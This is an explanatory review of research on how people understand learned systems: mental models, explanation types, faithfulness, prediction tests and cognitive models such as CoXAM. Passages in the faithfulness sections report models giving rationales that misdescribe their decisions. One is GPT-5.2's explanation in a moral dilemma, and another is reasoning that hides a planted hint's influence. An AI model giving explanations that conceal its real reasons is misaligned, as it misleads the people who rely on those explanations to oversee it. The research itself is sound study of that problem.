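# How people come to understand a learned system: explanations, diagrams, use and advice

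## What it means to understand a learned system

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Most spam filters, music recommenders, credit-scoring programs and chatbots are learned systems. Engineers choose the data and the training procedure, and training sets the numbers inside the program that determine how it responds to each input. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls the strategies that the company's chatbot, Claude, learns in training "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Some learned systems also keep learning after release, from one user's ratings and corrections. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, point out that only this user can then correct the system's mistakes.

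People can't find out what a learned system will do by reading its rules, so they have to find out some other way. Research on how well they manage this belongs mostly to human-computer interaction and explainable AI, the field that builds and tests explanations of learned systems. A bank clerk who checks one loan decision against the applicant's file, trusts the system, or likes its screen may seem to understand it, but may still have no idea what it will do with the next applicant.

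### Mental models

A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, used to predict what the system will do and to decide how to act on it. The idea is older than today's AI. Norman (1983), in *Mental Models*, watched people solve arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They cleared the machine before every problem, often pressing the key several times, although only one of the three types needed clearing. The habit worked on all three types, even though the users' picture of the machines was vague and partly wrong. Norman concluded that mental models are usually inaccurate and need only be good enough to get a workable result.

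How well someone needs to understand a system depends on what is at stake. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that their coding agent, an AI program that reads and edits files by itself, cannot open the files on the project's ignore list. If that belief is false, confidential data may go to an outside company without the programmer noticing.

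In *On Looking into the Black Box*, Rouse and Morris (1985) define mental models by their purposes, which are to let people describe a system, explain how it works and predict its future states. They concede that "mental model" is nearly a synonym for knowledge, and they doubt that anyone can capture a person's true mental model. In Norman's notation, *t* is the system, *M(t)* is the user's mental model of it, and *C(M(t))* is a researcher's reconstruction of that model from what the user did or said. The researcher never observes *M(t)*, and different tests yield different reconstructions.

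A study of a music recommender by Kulesza and colleagues popularised the distinction between functional and structural mental models of learned systems. A person with a functional model knows how to operate the system. A structural model adds how and why the system produces its outputs. A clerk who knows which fields to fill in has a functional model, and one who also knows that the system weighs income against debt has at least the start of a structural model. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to an AI writing assistant. This distinction does not cover everything people believe about AI systems. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies, also found people reasoning about these systems by analogy or as if they were human.

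A mental model is sound to the extent that it is accurate, and a structural mental model can be detailed but quite unsound. Kulesza and colleagues also consider completeness, which is how much of the system the mental model covers. They expect completeness to matter most when something breaks. For example, knowing how to use a computer is little help when it won't switch on.

### Explanations, and whether they are true

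A system small enough to write out in full helps here. Suppose a bank's system approves a loan when income minus twice the debt exceeds 10, with all amounts in thousands:

approve if income − 2 × debt > 10

An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 12 scores 40 − 24 = 16, so the system approves the loan. Training on past loans would have produced the debt multiplier of 2 and the approval threshold of 10, and the clerk sees neither. The clerk may instead see an explanation, and five kinds recur in the research.

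| Explanation | Content | For income 40, debt 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output | Income +40, debt −24 |
| Similar examples | Known cases that lie close to this one | An earlier applicant with income 42 and debt 13, whose loan the system approved |
| Rule | A condition under which the output stays the same | Income at least 40 and debt at most 12: approve |
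| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would change the output | With a debt of 15, refuse |
| Rationale | A written or drawn line of reasoning in support of the answer | "The applicant's income comfortably covers the debt." |

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested a working version of each of the first four. LIME, a feature attribution method, makes many slight variations of one input, runs the system on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The loan score is already a weighted sum, so the fit loses little. For a large neural network, the fit is an approximation that holds only near that input. Anchor searches for a rule that makes inputs satisfying it highly likely to get the same output. A prototype model classifies an input by the most similar stored case and shows that case. Their decision-boundary method samples variations of an input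 to find ones that flip the output, keeps the one with the fewest edits and shows the steps that lead to it.

Rationales are the kind of explanation that chatbot users see most often. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a language model may produce its rationale before or after its answer. Rationales that come first include chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model generates on the way to its answer.

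*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one decision, from global explanations, which cover the system in general. All five entries in the table are local explanations, and the formula itself would be a global one.

Explanations can also be sound or unsound, depending on how truthfully they describe the system. For a single output, the usual term is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the process that produced that output. The rationale in the table is roughly faithful, but if the bank's system had ignored debt, the same sentence would read just as well and be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It warns against confusing the two, because an explanation that is plausible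 but unfaithful may be the worst case.

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For a feature attribution on a text, they delete the words with the highest scores and check whether the model's confidence in its answer falls, then keep only those words and check whether the answer stays the same. For a rationale, they insert a word that changes the model's answer and look for that word in the new rationale. The attribution test is limited because a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model normally receives, and the rationale test because a rationale can mention the inserted word while misdescribing everything else. Sun treats faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning and compare the explanation with it.

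### Four routes to a mental model

A person can learn about a system by being told about it, through a tutorial, a rule or a rationale. A clerk can immediately learn something this way that they might never work out from cases, such as that debt counts double. But what the clerk is told can also be wrong, and they have little to check it against.

Being shown means studying a diagram or picture, such as a chart of how the score falls as debt rises or an image of what one part of a neural network responds to. A diagram can show how the parts of a system connect, which an explanation of a single decision rarely does. But someone chose what to draw, and the reader has to know how to read it.

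A clerk who uses the system sees its real inputs and outputs without relying on an author's account of them. But use shows only the cases that arise. At a branch where all the applicants have about the same debt, a clerk could work for years without seeing that debt matters, unless the clerk deliberately enters invented applicants.

Advising means giving the system labels, corrections, rules or demonstrations to change what it does; Kulesza and colleagues call it debugging. It supplies the same cases as use and also shows how the system responds to correction. Say the system refuses an applicant with income 40 and debt 16, whose score is 8. The clerk marks the refusal as a mistake, and the system retrains. The clerk can then check whether the system approves only that applicant or also someone with income 60 and debt 26, whose score was also 8. The result shows whether the correction stayed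 local or changed something general, which passive use would not have revealed. Mueller and colleagues, who count such corrective tasks as a form of "explanation-as-exploration", see promise in them for that reason. However, the clerk's advice changes the system the clerk is trying to learn, so a mental model that was sound last week may be out of date.

In practice, the routes to understanding a system overlap. A clerk whose system prints a reason under each decision is using the system and reading explanations of it at the same time, so an experiment must be designed with some care to tell which of the two led to the clerk's understanding.

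### Four ways to measure it

Researchers have four main ways of finding out what a person has understood. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* found that the choice among them depends more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of mental models.

Current tests of whether a person can predict a system's output derive from those proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In forward simulation, a person predicts the system's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the system's output for it, often with an explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. Simulation accuracy is the share of outputs the person predicts correctly. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) represents what a person infers from an input *x*, its output and its explanation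 as a function *h*, where *h(x′)* is the output the person expects on another input *x′*. If the explanation gives no basis for an inference, *h(x′)* is blank. A good explanation should therefore let a person predict outputs on other inputs, and those predictions should match what the system does.

**Describing the system.** People explain in their own words how the system works, draw it, or answer questions about it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest breaking such an account into concepts, relations and propositions and counting how many also occur in an expert's account. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) used both prediction and description. Participants first predicted an AI's decisions and then rated how relevant each feature was. The paper treats the predictions as an implicit measure of participants' mental models and the ratings as a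 direct one.

**Deciding well with its help.** In a decision task, people make their own decisions with the system's advice, and the researcher scores those decisions. A common failure is over-reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong.

People can rate their own understanding on a questionnaire by marking how far they agree with statements about themselves. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) words one item of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale as "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works." Other items cover whether the explanations are satisfying and useful, so a total score combines how well people feel they understand the model with how much they approve of the explanations.

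### How the measures come apart

Suppose the clerk now has a wrong mental model of the loan system, in which applicants with an income above 35 are approved. Four applicants are enough to show how this mental model would perform on a prediction test.

| Income | Debt | Score | System | Clerk's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 16 | approves | approve (correct) |
| 40 | 16 | 8 | refuses | approve (wrong) |
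| 30 | 12 | 6 | refuses | refuse (correct) |
| 30 | 5 | 20 | approves | refuse (wrong) |

A correct prediction on the first applicant is weak evidence about the clerk's mental model, because the wrong belief and the true formula give the same answer there. Among applicants with a debt of 12.5, the score exceeds 10 exactly when income exceeds 35, so the clerk would reach a simulation accuracy of 100% on a test of only these applicants. Counterfactual simulation catches the error only if it changes the right feature. The clerk would be wrong if the first applicant's debt rose from 12 to 16, but right if the income fell from 40 to 30 instead. If asked to describe the system, the clerk would reveal the mistake in one sentence.

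Knowledge of the task can also make people's predictions of a system more accurate than their understanding of it warrants. If the system is usually right about who will repay a loan, an experienced lender can predict its answers just by judging the applicants. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by balancing their test cases between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong.

Describing a system and predicting what it will do also require different abilities. Norman thought people's ability to "run" their mental models was severely limited, and a clerk who can recite the loan formula may still make arithmetic mistakes when the queue is long. People can also predict well without being able to explain how they do it. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separate comprehension, or knowing that, from enabledness, or knowing how. Their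 example is the native English speaker who always picks the right present tense but cannot explain the choice. A clerk who has handled thousands of applications may have a similar feel for the system. And a clerk with the formula on a card could predict every case without knowing why debt should count twice. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) addresses this kind of gap when it denies that replicating a process implies understanding it.

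People's decisions depend on more than their understanding of the system. Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish a person's mental model of the domain, of how the AI processes information, and of how the strengths of person and AI complement each other. A clerk who knows lending well may overrule bad approvals without understanding the system well, and someone who accepts every output will also score well if the system is nearly always right. A newcomer who has learned the system's formula can predict a refusal without recognising it as a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues therefore advise using more than one method. They treat the idea that good performance indicates a good mental model as a hypothesis to be checked for each system.

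Self-ratings are the least direct measure of understanding, since they record how well people feel they understand. After a morning of applicants with debts near 12.5, the clerk who believes in the income rule has been right every time and so has no reason to report doubt.

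## Tests of whether explanations let people predict the system

A prediction test ignores how confident the clerk feels and counts only how many outputs the clerk predicts correctly. A clerk who gets 75% right after reading explanations might have got 75% right anyway, so the researcher also needs a score from people who saw the same cases without explanations. The usual measure is the difference:

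gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

### How the tests work

Hase and Bansal ran forward simulation in four steps. Students studied 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's output. They then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without access to the examples. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and then they predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. Counterfactual simulation needed no study examples. Students predicted the output for each changed input twice, once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

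A prediction test doesn't work if the explanation reveals the output. If the clerk sees an applicant's feature attribution, income +40 and debt −24, while predicting the decision on that applicant, the clerk only has to add the two numbers and compare 16 with 10. A perfect score wouldn't show that the clerk had learned how the system decides. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that used the same cases for explaining and testing. In their own tests, Hase and Bansal avoided the problem by explaining only the examples people studied beforehand or, in the counterfactual test, only the original input.

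Other researchers take the explanations away before the test. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) highlighted influential words while people were learning about a classifier, then removed the highlights. The test then measures what people have learned about the system, since they can no longer read it off the screen. Removing the explanations also strains people's memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the study examples, so Arora and colleagues put one test case after every two training cases.

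Explanations can stay on screen during a prediction test if they don't contain the answer. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people predicted how an AI would classify a curve, and a heatmap marked the stretch that the decision depended on. The class depended on whether that stretch held a peak or a valley, which the heatmap did not show.

### The baseline problem

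Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A reader who knows every answer, but nothing about the model, can score 80 by predicting the correct answer each time. Only the 20 errors can show whether the reader knows anything about this model in particular. If explanations help the reader foresee 5 of the errors, with no mistakes elsewhere, the score rises to 85. If they help the reader foresee 10 errors but also lead the reader to expect errors on 10 questions that the model gets right, the score is 70 + 10 = 80. The score has not improved, although the reader now foresees half the errors.

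Hase and Bansal used a balanced test in which the model was wrong in half the cases, so someone who always predicted the correct answer as the model's output would score only 50%. In the counterfactual test, they chose the changed inputs so that the output stayed the same half the time, and someone who always repeated the original output would also score 50%. A balanced test contains far more model errors than a person would meet at work, so the scores are a poor guide to how often that person would predict the model correctly in ordinary work.

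Another solution is to pick a task that people do poorly. Arora and colleagues used fake and genuine hotel reviews, which people tell apart only about 60% of the time, while the study's two classifiers were right 88% and 90% of the time. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) used a language model as the reader and kept only the follow-up questions on which the reader and the tested model disagreed about the right answer. The reader would therefore predict wrongly if it relied on its own knowledge.

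A high baseline also leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 85% is a normalised gain of 25%, while a rise from 50% to 55% is a gain of 10%. Dividing each rise by the largest rise possible makes studies with different baselines easier to compare. It can't show whether the extra correct predictions were for cases where the model made errors or for questions that the reader had simply got wrong before.

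### Few reliable gains from the older methods

Hase and Bansal tested LIME, Anchor, the prototype model, the decision-boundary method and a composite of all four. One task was to label sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to predict from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics, took a total of 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. Without explanations, they averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the census records.

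Only two gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points across both kinds of simulation, and the prototype model raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by almost 10 points across both kinds of data. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for the prototype model. The composite gave students the most information, but it raised accuracy by under 4 points on the reviews and almost nothing on the census records. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would look significant by luck, so the evidence for the two significant gains is weaker than it seems. Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

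Some of the failures are easy to understand from individual examples. For a positive review of a "bittersweet" film, Anchor gave that one word as its rule. When the word was changed to "teary", the rule no longer applied, so students had no basis for a prediction. The model's output had switched to negative, which only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods predicted. The clerk would have the same trouble applying the rule "income at least 40 and debt at most 12: approve" to an applicant whose debt is 13, because the rule gives only the conditions that are enough for approval, and the clerk needs to know what would prevent it.

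The same students made both rounds of predictions on the same inputs. Hase and Bansal credit any improvement to the explanations, but in the second round students also saw each input again and, in the forward test, each study example. They may have done better because they had more time to think. This practice should raise the second score, though, which makes it more striking that so few of the gains were reliable.

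Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each kind of explanation to a different group of about 25 people, with 173 participants in all. They compared a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, with BERT, a neural network that reads words in context. Participants first guessed whether the classifier had labeled a review fake or genuine. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence in its output, without changing what the review said about the stay, and could see the confidence change as they typed. They made about 7.5 edits per review, so each person saw the classifier respond to about 225 different texts.

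For BERT, some groups saw highlights from LIME or from integrated gradients. Integrated gradients is a feature attribution method that adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a neutral starting point to the real text. Other groups saw word weights from a second linear model, which Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate BERT and which reproduced 88% of its outputs. One of these groups also saw the 20 strongest words for each class.

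| Classifier | Explanation during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Test reviews whose output people flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Word weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT | The same, plus the word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

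No explanation reliably improved prediction, even for the linear model, which researchers often call inherently interpretable. The accuracy figures include guesses from early in training, before people had learned much, which could hide a small improvement. The editing results were clearer, and showed that the linear model's weights helped people mostly while they were on screen. People who could see the weights flipped 37% of the model's outputs, against 8% for people who couldn't. Once the weights were removed, the two groups flipped outputs at about the same rate, although people who had trained with the weights still lowered the model's confidence by 3 points more.

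The word lists are the exception, because that benefit lasted into the test. People who had seen them flipped BERT's output two and a half times as often as people who had seen no explanation, but were no better at predicting it. They may have learned a few words that push the output one way. Someone who has noticed that "my" and "family" make a review look fake can lower the confidence by changing "My family and I" to "We", but to predict the label of a new review, they would have to weigh all its words against each other. So people can learn to change a system's output without learning to predict it, and a study that tests only prediction would miss this.

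### Predicting a chatbot from its own explanation

Unlike the models that LIME and similar methods explain from outside, a chatbot can write its own rationale. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested whether such rationales help people and other language models predict a chatbot's answers. They used yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, from StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions require unstated background knowledge. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, all from 2024 or earlier, each wrote either step-by-step reasoning before answering or a justification afterward.

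The human part of the study used GPT-4's rationales for 50 questions, each with seven changed versions. Language models wrote three of the versions, and the other four each changed the question in a set way. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw the original question, a "robot's" answer to it and one changed question. They predicted whether the robot would answer yes or no to the changed question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and wrote a sentence or so explaining their prediction. In the second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation for its original answer.

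One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model answered no. Its explanation mentioned that Oscars and pins have different shapes and weights, and that the game would probably damage the Oscars. In the changed question, someone had modified the Oscars to match the pins in size, shape and weight. This removes the first reason, which suggests that the answer should now be yes, but the likely damage is still a reason for no. A reader can therefore understand the explanation without knowing which reason affected the model's answer.

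| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced with a similar or broader one | 76% | 80% |
| A changed premise ("If the Oscars were…") | 36% | 40% |
| A stronger or weaker quantifier ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
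| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was 2 points. Each row of the table covers 100 questions, so the largest gain is six more correct predictions, and Hong and Roth say the study is too small to measure small effects reliably. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, so the explanations made people feel much better able to predict the robot while improving their predictions only slightly, if at all.

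Even the 2 points may not come from the explanations. The second phase's instructions include thanks for continuing, and its questions are the same, so the same people made both predictions, always without the explanation first. No comparison group answered twice without explanations, so the design can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of seeing a question again, which might improve predictions, or of boredom, which might worsen them. The same problem applies to the rise in confidence, though the rise seems too large to come from familiarity alone.

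The 36% for changed premises is below the 50% expected from guessing, so people must have held a wrong expectation fairly consistently. The instructions may have contributed, because one of their sample lines of reasoning was to expect the opposite answer when the new question reverses a condition.

The participants' notes show when explanations helped. People predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question. For example, one participant used an explanation that mentioned a national program of free and cheap school lunches to predict the model's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations did not help when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not addressed. Some misled people, who abandoned correct predictions because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

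Language models appeared to benefit far more than people from the explanations. When Hong and Roth gave the same task to two models acting as judges, the mean gain was about 0.30 for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, compared with 0.02 for people. Step-by-step reasoning and after-the-fact justifications helped about equally.

These numbers are not comparable, because people had to choose yes or no every time, while the judges could decline to guess and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. On questions with a changed premise, the weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answer in 40.6% of cases without its step-by-step reasoning and was right in 83.3% of those, for a score of 0.406 × 0.833 = 0.338. With the reasoning, it made a prediction in 76.4% of cases and was right in 84.4% of those, for a score of 0.645. The score rose by 0.307, mostly because the judge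 declined less often; the accuracy of its predictions rose by only about 0.01. If the judge had been forced to guess in the cases it declined, and had been right about half the time, the two scores would have been about 0.635 and 0.763, a gain of 0.128.

When the changed question came with added facts, the stronger judge almost never refused to predict, and the same kind of reasoning raised its score by only 0.01. So most of the judges' average gain comes from a greater willingness to predict rather than from more accurate predictions. That is still useful, since the weaker judge covered many more cases without becoming less accurate. The judges are also a poor substitute for the participants, whose yes/no predictions they matched only about 60% of the time.

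Hong and Roth also measured anchoring, but only in the judges. Anchoring here means predicting that the model will repeat its first answer. Explanations usually reduced it, most of all when GPT-4's first answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question. In those cases, the judges predicted a repeat 20 to 30 percentage points less often. The pattern was uneven for the rationales of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. With Llama 3.3's after-the-fact justifications, the weaker judge predicted a repeat of wrong first answers about 30 points less often on questions written by a language model, while the stronger judge did so 3 to 4 points more often.

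A drop in anchoring after a wrong answer is an improvement only if the new predictions match what the model does. Hong and Roth treat the drop itself as an improvement, which confuses predicting a model with correcting it. A model that gets the first question wrong may well make the same mistake on the second, and a judge that repeats the wrong answer has then predicted the model correctly. Someone who knows the loan system's formula should expect it to keep refusing the same sort of applicant, even when that applicant is a good risk.

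### Whether an unfaithful explanation can still help

Hong and Roth allow that a rationale can help people predict a model even if the model made it up afterwards, and they do not claim that the rationales in their study are faithful. Mayne and colleagues instead judge how faithful an explanation is by how much it helps an observer predict the model on related inputs, so under their definition an explanation could hardly be useful but unfaithful.

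Such explanations are possible under the older definition, in which a faithful explanation matches the process that produced the output. Suppose the bank's system ignores debt and uses rent instead, and applicants with large debts usually pay high rents. The rationale "the applicant's income comfortably covers the debt" then misdescribes the system, but it still helps the clerk predict most decisions because debt and rent are correlated. It fails for applicants with large debts and low rents, so whether a test exposes the rationale as false depends on whether the test includes such applicants.

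Mayne and colleagues produced the largest set of results on this question. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make and explain yes/no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer on a similar case, with and without the explanation. Most of the similar cases were real records that differed from the original in one or two features, such as the patient's age. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model. The normalised gain was between 11% and 37%.

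They then replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. This other model had no access to the process the explanation was supposed to describe, yet its explanations helped nearly as much. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five model families, the replacement explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit of the originals.

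Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remainder, which appeared in every family, and take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. That seems a fair reading, but most of the gain doesn't require such knowledge. An explanation that mentions age and chest pain shows the predictor which factors a competent judge of heart disease would consider, and most strong models use much the same factors. This is the baseline problem again, because the predictor gets better at the task and so matches a model that is good at it.

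*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026), a follow-up, found the same thing with a different kind of question. Three small models answered questions about a passage of text, and a language-model judge predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. Step-by-step reasoning from Llama 3 raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 24 points for Llama 3 itself and by about 18 points on average for the other two models. In one case, the judge read in the reasoning that the passage, which it already had, never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and it correctly switched to predicting that the model would give no answer about when the office was founded.

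Justifications written after the answer raised accuracy by only 3 to 4 points in this study, although in the January study they had helped as much as step-by-step reasoning. How much a type of explanation helps evidently depends a lot on the questions.

Explanations can also mislead. In Mayne and colleagues' study, between about 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car carry on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so anyone who had believed the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

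Evidence from people suggests a more limited role for unfaithful explanations. Baer and colleagues divided 200 people into four groups and varied how much the highlighted stretch of a curve overlapped with the part that determined its class. They could set this overlap exactly because the "AI" was a simulation with a known rule. Participants had no prior knowledge of the curves to rely on.

| Overlap with the true region | Mean prediction accuracy |
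|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Chance was 50%, so an explanation that was 70% correct was nearly worthless here. The difference between explanations that were 100% and 85% correct was too uncertain to support a conclusion. When an explanation can't teach people anything about the task, its correctness matters a great deal. Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether a bad heatmap is worse than none. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs, and only 12 of those 23 could name the rule.

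People may also misread a rationale in which every sentence is accurate. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted single sentences from a model's reasoning about simple maths problems and recorded which later sentences changed. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed a given later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. In one problem about a runner, the later sentence stated that each sprint was 60 metres. Removing the earlier sentence that gave this distance did not change it, but removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The study didn't test whether the reasoning helped people predict the model's answers, but it does show that readers who find a rationale easy to follow may be wrong about how the model used it.

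Training can make a model's rationales more predictive, but so far mostly in one narrow case. Hase and Potts rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict its answers. When the researchers planted a hint in the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, training improved detection of the hint's influence by 35 points. On ordinary follow-up questions, training improved prediction by 2 points. A model can learn to mention one planted hint much more easily than it can learn to set out the criteria it applies to questions in general.

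These results show that an explanation can help a language-model reader predict a model's answers without describing the process inside the model that produced them, so a gain in prediction is not by itself evidence of faithfulness. It is unclear how far this holds for people, because Mayne and colleagues tested only language models, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that such readers can bypass explanations. A better test would give separate groups of people the model's own explanation, another model's explanation or none, and would include many cases that the model gets wrong. Even a clear result would apply only to prediction, and Baer and colleagues caution that better prediction need not mean that people work better with a system.

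## Models of the human reader, and language models used in place of people

Prediction tests with people are slow and costly, so researchers have tried two substitutes for human participants. One is a cognitive model, a program that imitates the steps of a person's reasoning, including the lapses. Researchers adjust it until its answers resemble those of real people. The other is a language-model simulator, which needs no human data. Researchers give a language model the explanations of a learned system and ask it to predict that system's outputs.

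### CoXAM, a model of people reading rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a cognitive model, CoXAM, to compare two ways of explaining a whole system. One is a set of weights to multiply and add, as in the loan formula. The other is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether the income is above 35. The system was a small neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types using six attributes. Both explanations approximated the network, agreeing with it on 90% of the test cases.

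The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud as they worked, and identified seven strategies.

| Task | Explanation | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | Weights | Multiplies and adds roughly, skipping small terms |
| Predict the output | Weights | Judges by impression whether the attributes that matter are high or low |
| Predict the output | Tree | Follows the questions from the top |
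| Flip the output | Weights | Calculates how far to change one attribute |
| Flip the output | Weights | Estimates that change by impression |
| Flip the output | Tree | Moves one attribute across a cut-off |
| Flip the output | Either | Repeats a change made earlier |

The paper calls the flipping task counterfactual simulation, but it is harder than the usual version because people had to find the change themselves.

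CoXAM stores each weight as one item in memory. A question in the tree takes several items: the attribute, the cut-off and where each branch leads. Each item has a strength *A*:

A = ln(sum of 1/√t over past uses) − mismatches + noise

Here *t* is the time since each use, and a mismatch is a detail of the item that differs from what the person is trying to recall. Recall succeeds if *A* is above a threshold that differs between people. Suppose the clerk used the weight on debt twice, 4 and 25 seconds ago, and a cut-off once, 100 seconds ago. Without noise or mismatches, the weight has a strength of ln(1/2 + 1/5) = −0.36 and the cut-off has a strength of ln(1/10) = −2.3. A clerk with a threshold of −1 would recall the weight but not the cut-off.

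CoXAM then chooses a strategy by weighing its chance of success against the time it takes:

value = chance of success − cost of time × expected time

Bin Rawshan and colleagues collected 27,600 answers from 340 people online. Another 300 had failed questions about how to read the screen, so the results describe roughly the better half of those who tried. The researchers tuned three numbers in CoXAM to fit each person's 40 forward predictions: the recall threshold, the penalty for time and the amount of noise in decisions. Across 12 conditions, the simulated accuracies correlated at 0.91 with the real ones and were typically within 2 percentage points. For the flipping task, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. These figures come from the same answers used for tuning, so they show that CoXAM can reproduce people's results, which is easier than predicting those of new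 people.

### One applicant, two remembered explanations

Suppose the clerk has studied the loan formula, which approves an applicant if income − 2 × debt > 10, and also a tree that approximates it. The tree refuses if income is 35 or less, otherwise refuses if debt is above 13, and otherwise approves. An applicant has an income of 37 and a debt of 14. The formula gives a score of 9, so the system refuses.

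| What the clerk remembers | Working | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The whole tree | 37 is above 35; 14 is above 13 | refuse (correct) |
| The tree, with 15 as the debt cut-off | 37 is above 35; 14 is below 15 | approve (wrong) |
| Only the tree's first question | 37 is above 35; then nothing | a guess |
| The weights, with exact arithmetic | 37 − 28 = 9 | refuse (correct) |
| The weights, rounding to the nearest ten | 40 − 20 = 20 | approve (wrong) |
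| Only that income helps and debt hurts | Income looks high enough, debt looks low | approve (wrong) |

A clerk using the tree can misremember a cut-off and take the wrong branch. One of the students made this mistake, comparing a value with 0.56 when the cut-off was 0.72. With the weights, errors come from arithmetic or from an impression too coarse for a close case. An applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 scores 40, and every version in the table that reaches an answer gives the right one. A test of only easy applicants would therefore miss all these differences.

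### What CoXAM says about three findings

**Flipping an output is harder than predicting one.** On the wine data, people who had studied weights flipped the output in 43.6% of trials, and people who had studied a tree did so in 26.8%. In CoXAM, working backwards takes effort, so simulated people often repeat an earlier change instead. CoXAM attributes about 43% of the tree group's trials to this shortcut, which succeeded only 21% to 33% of the time in simulation.

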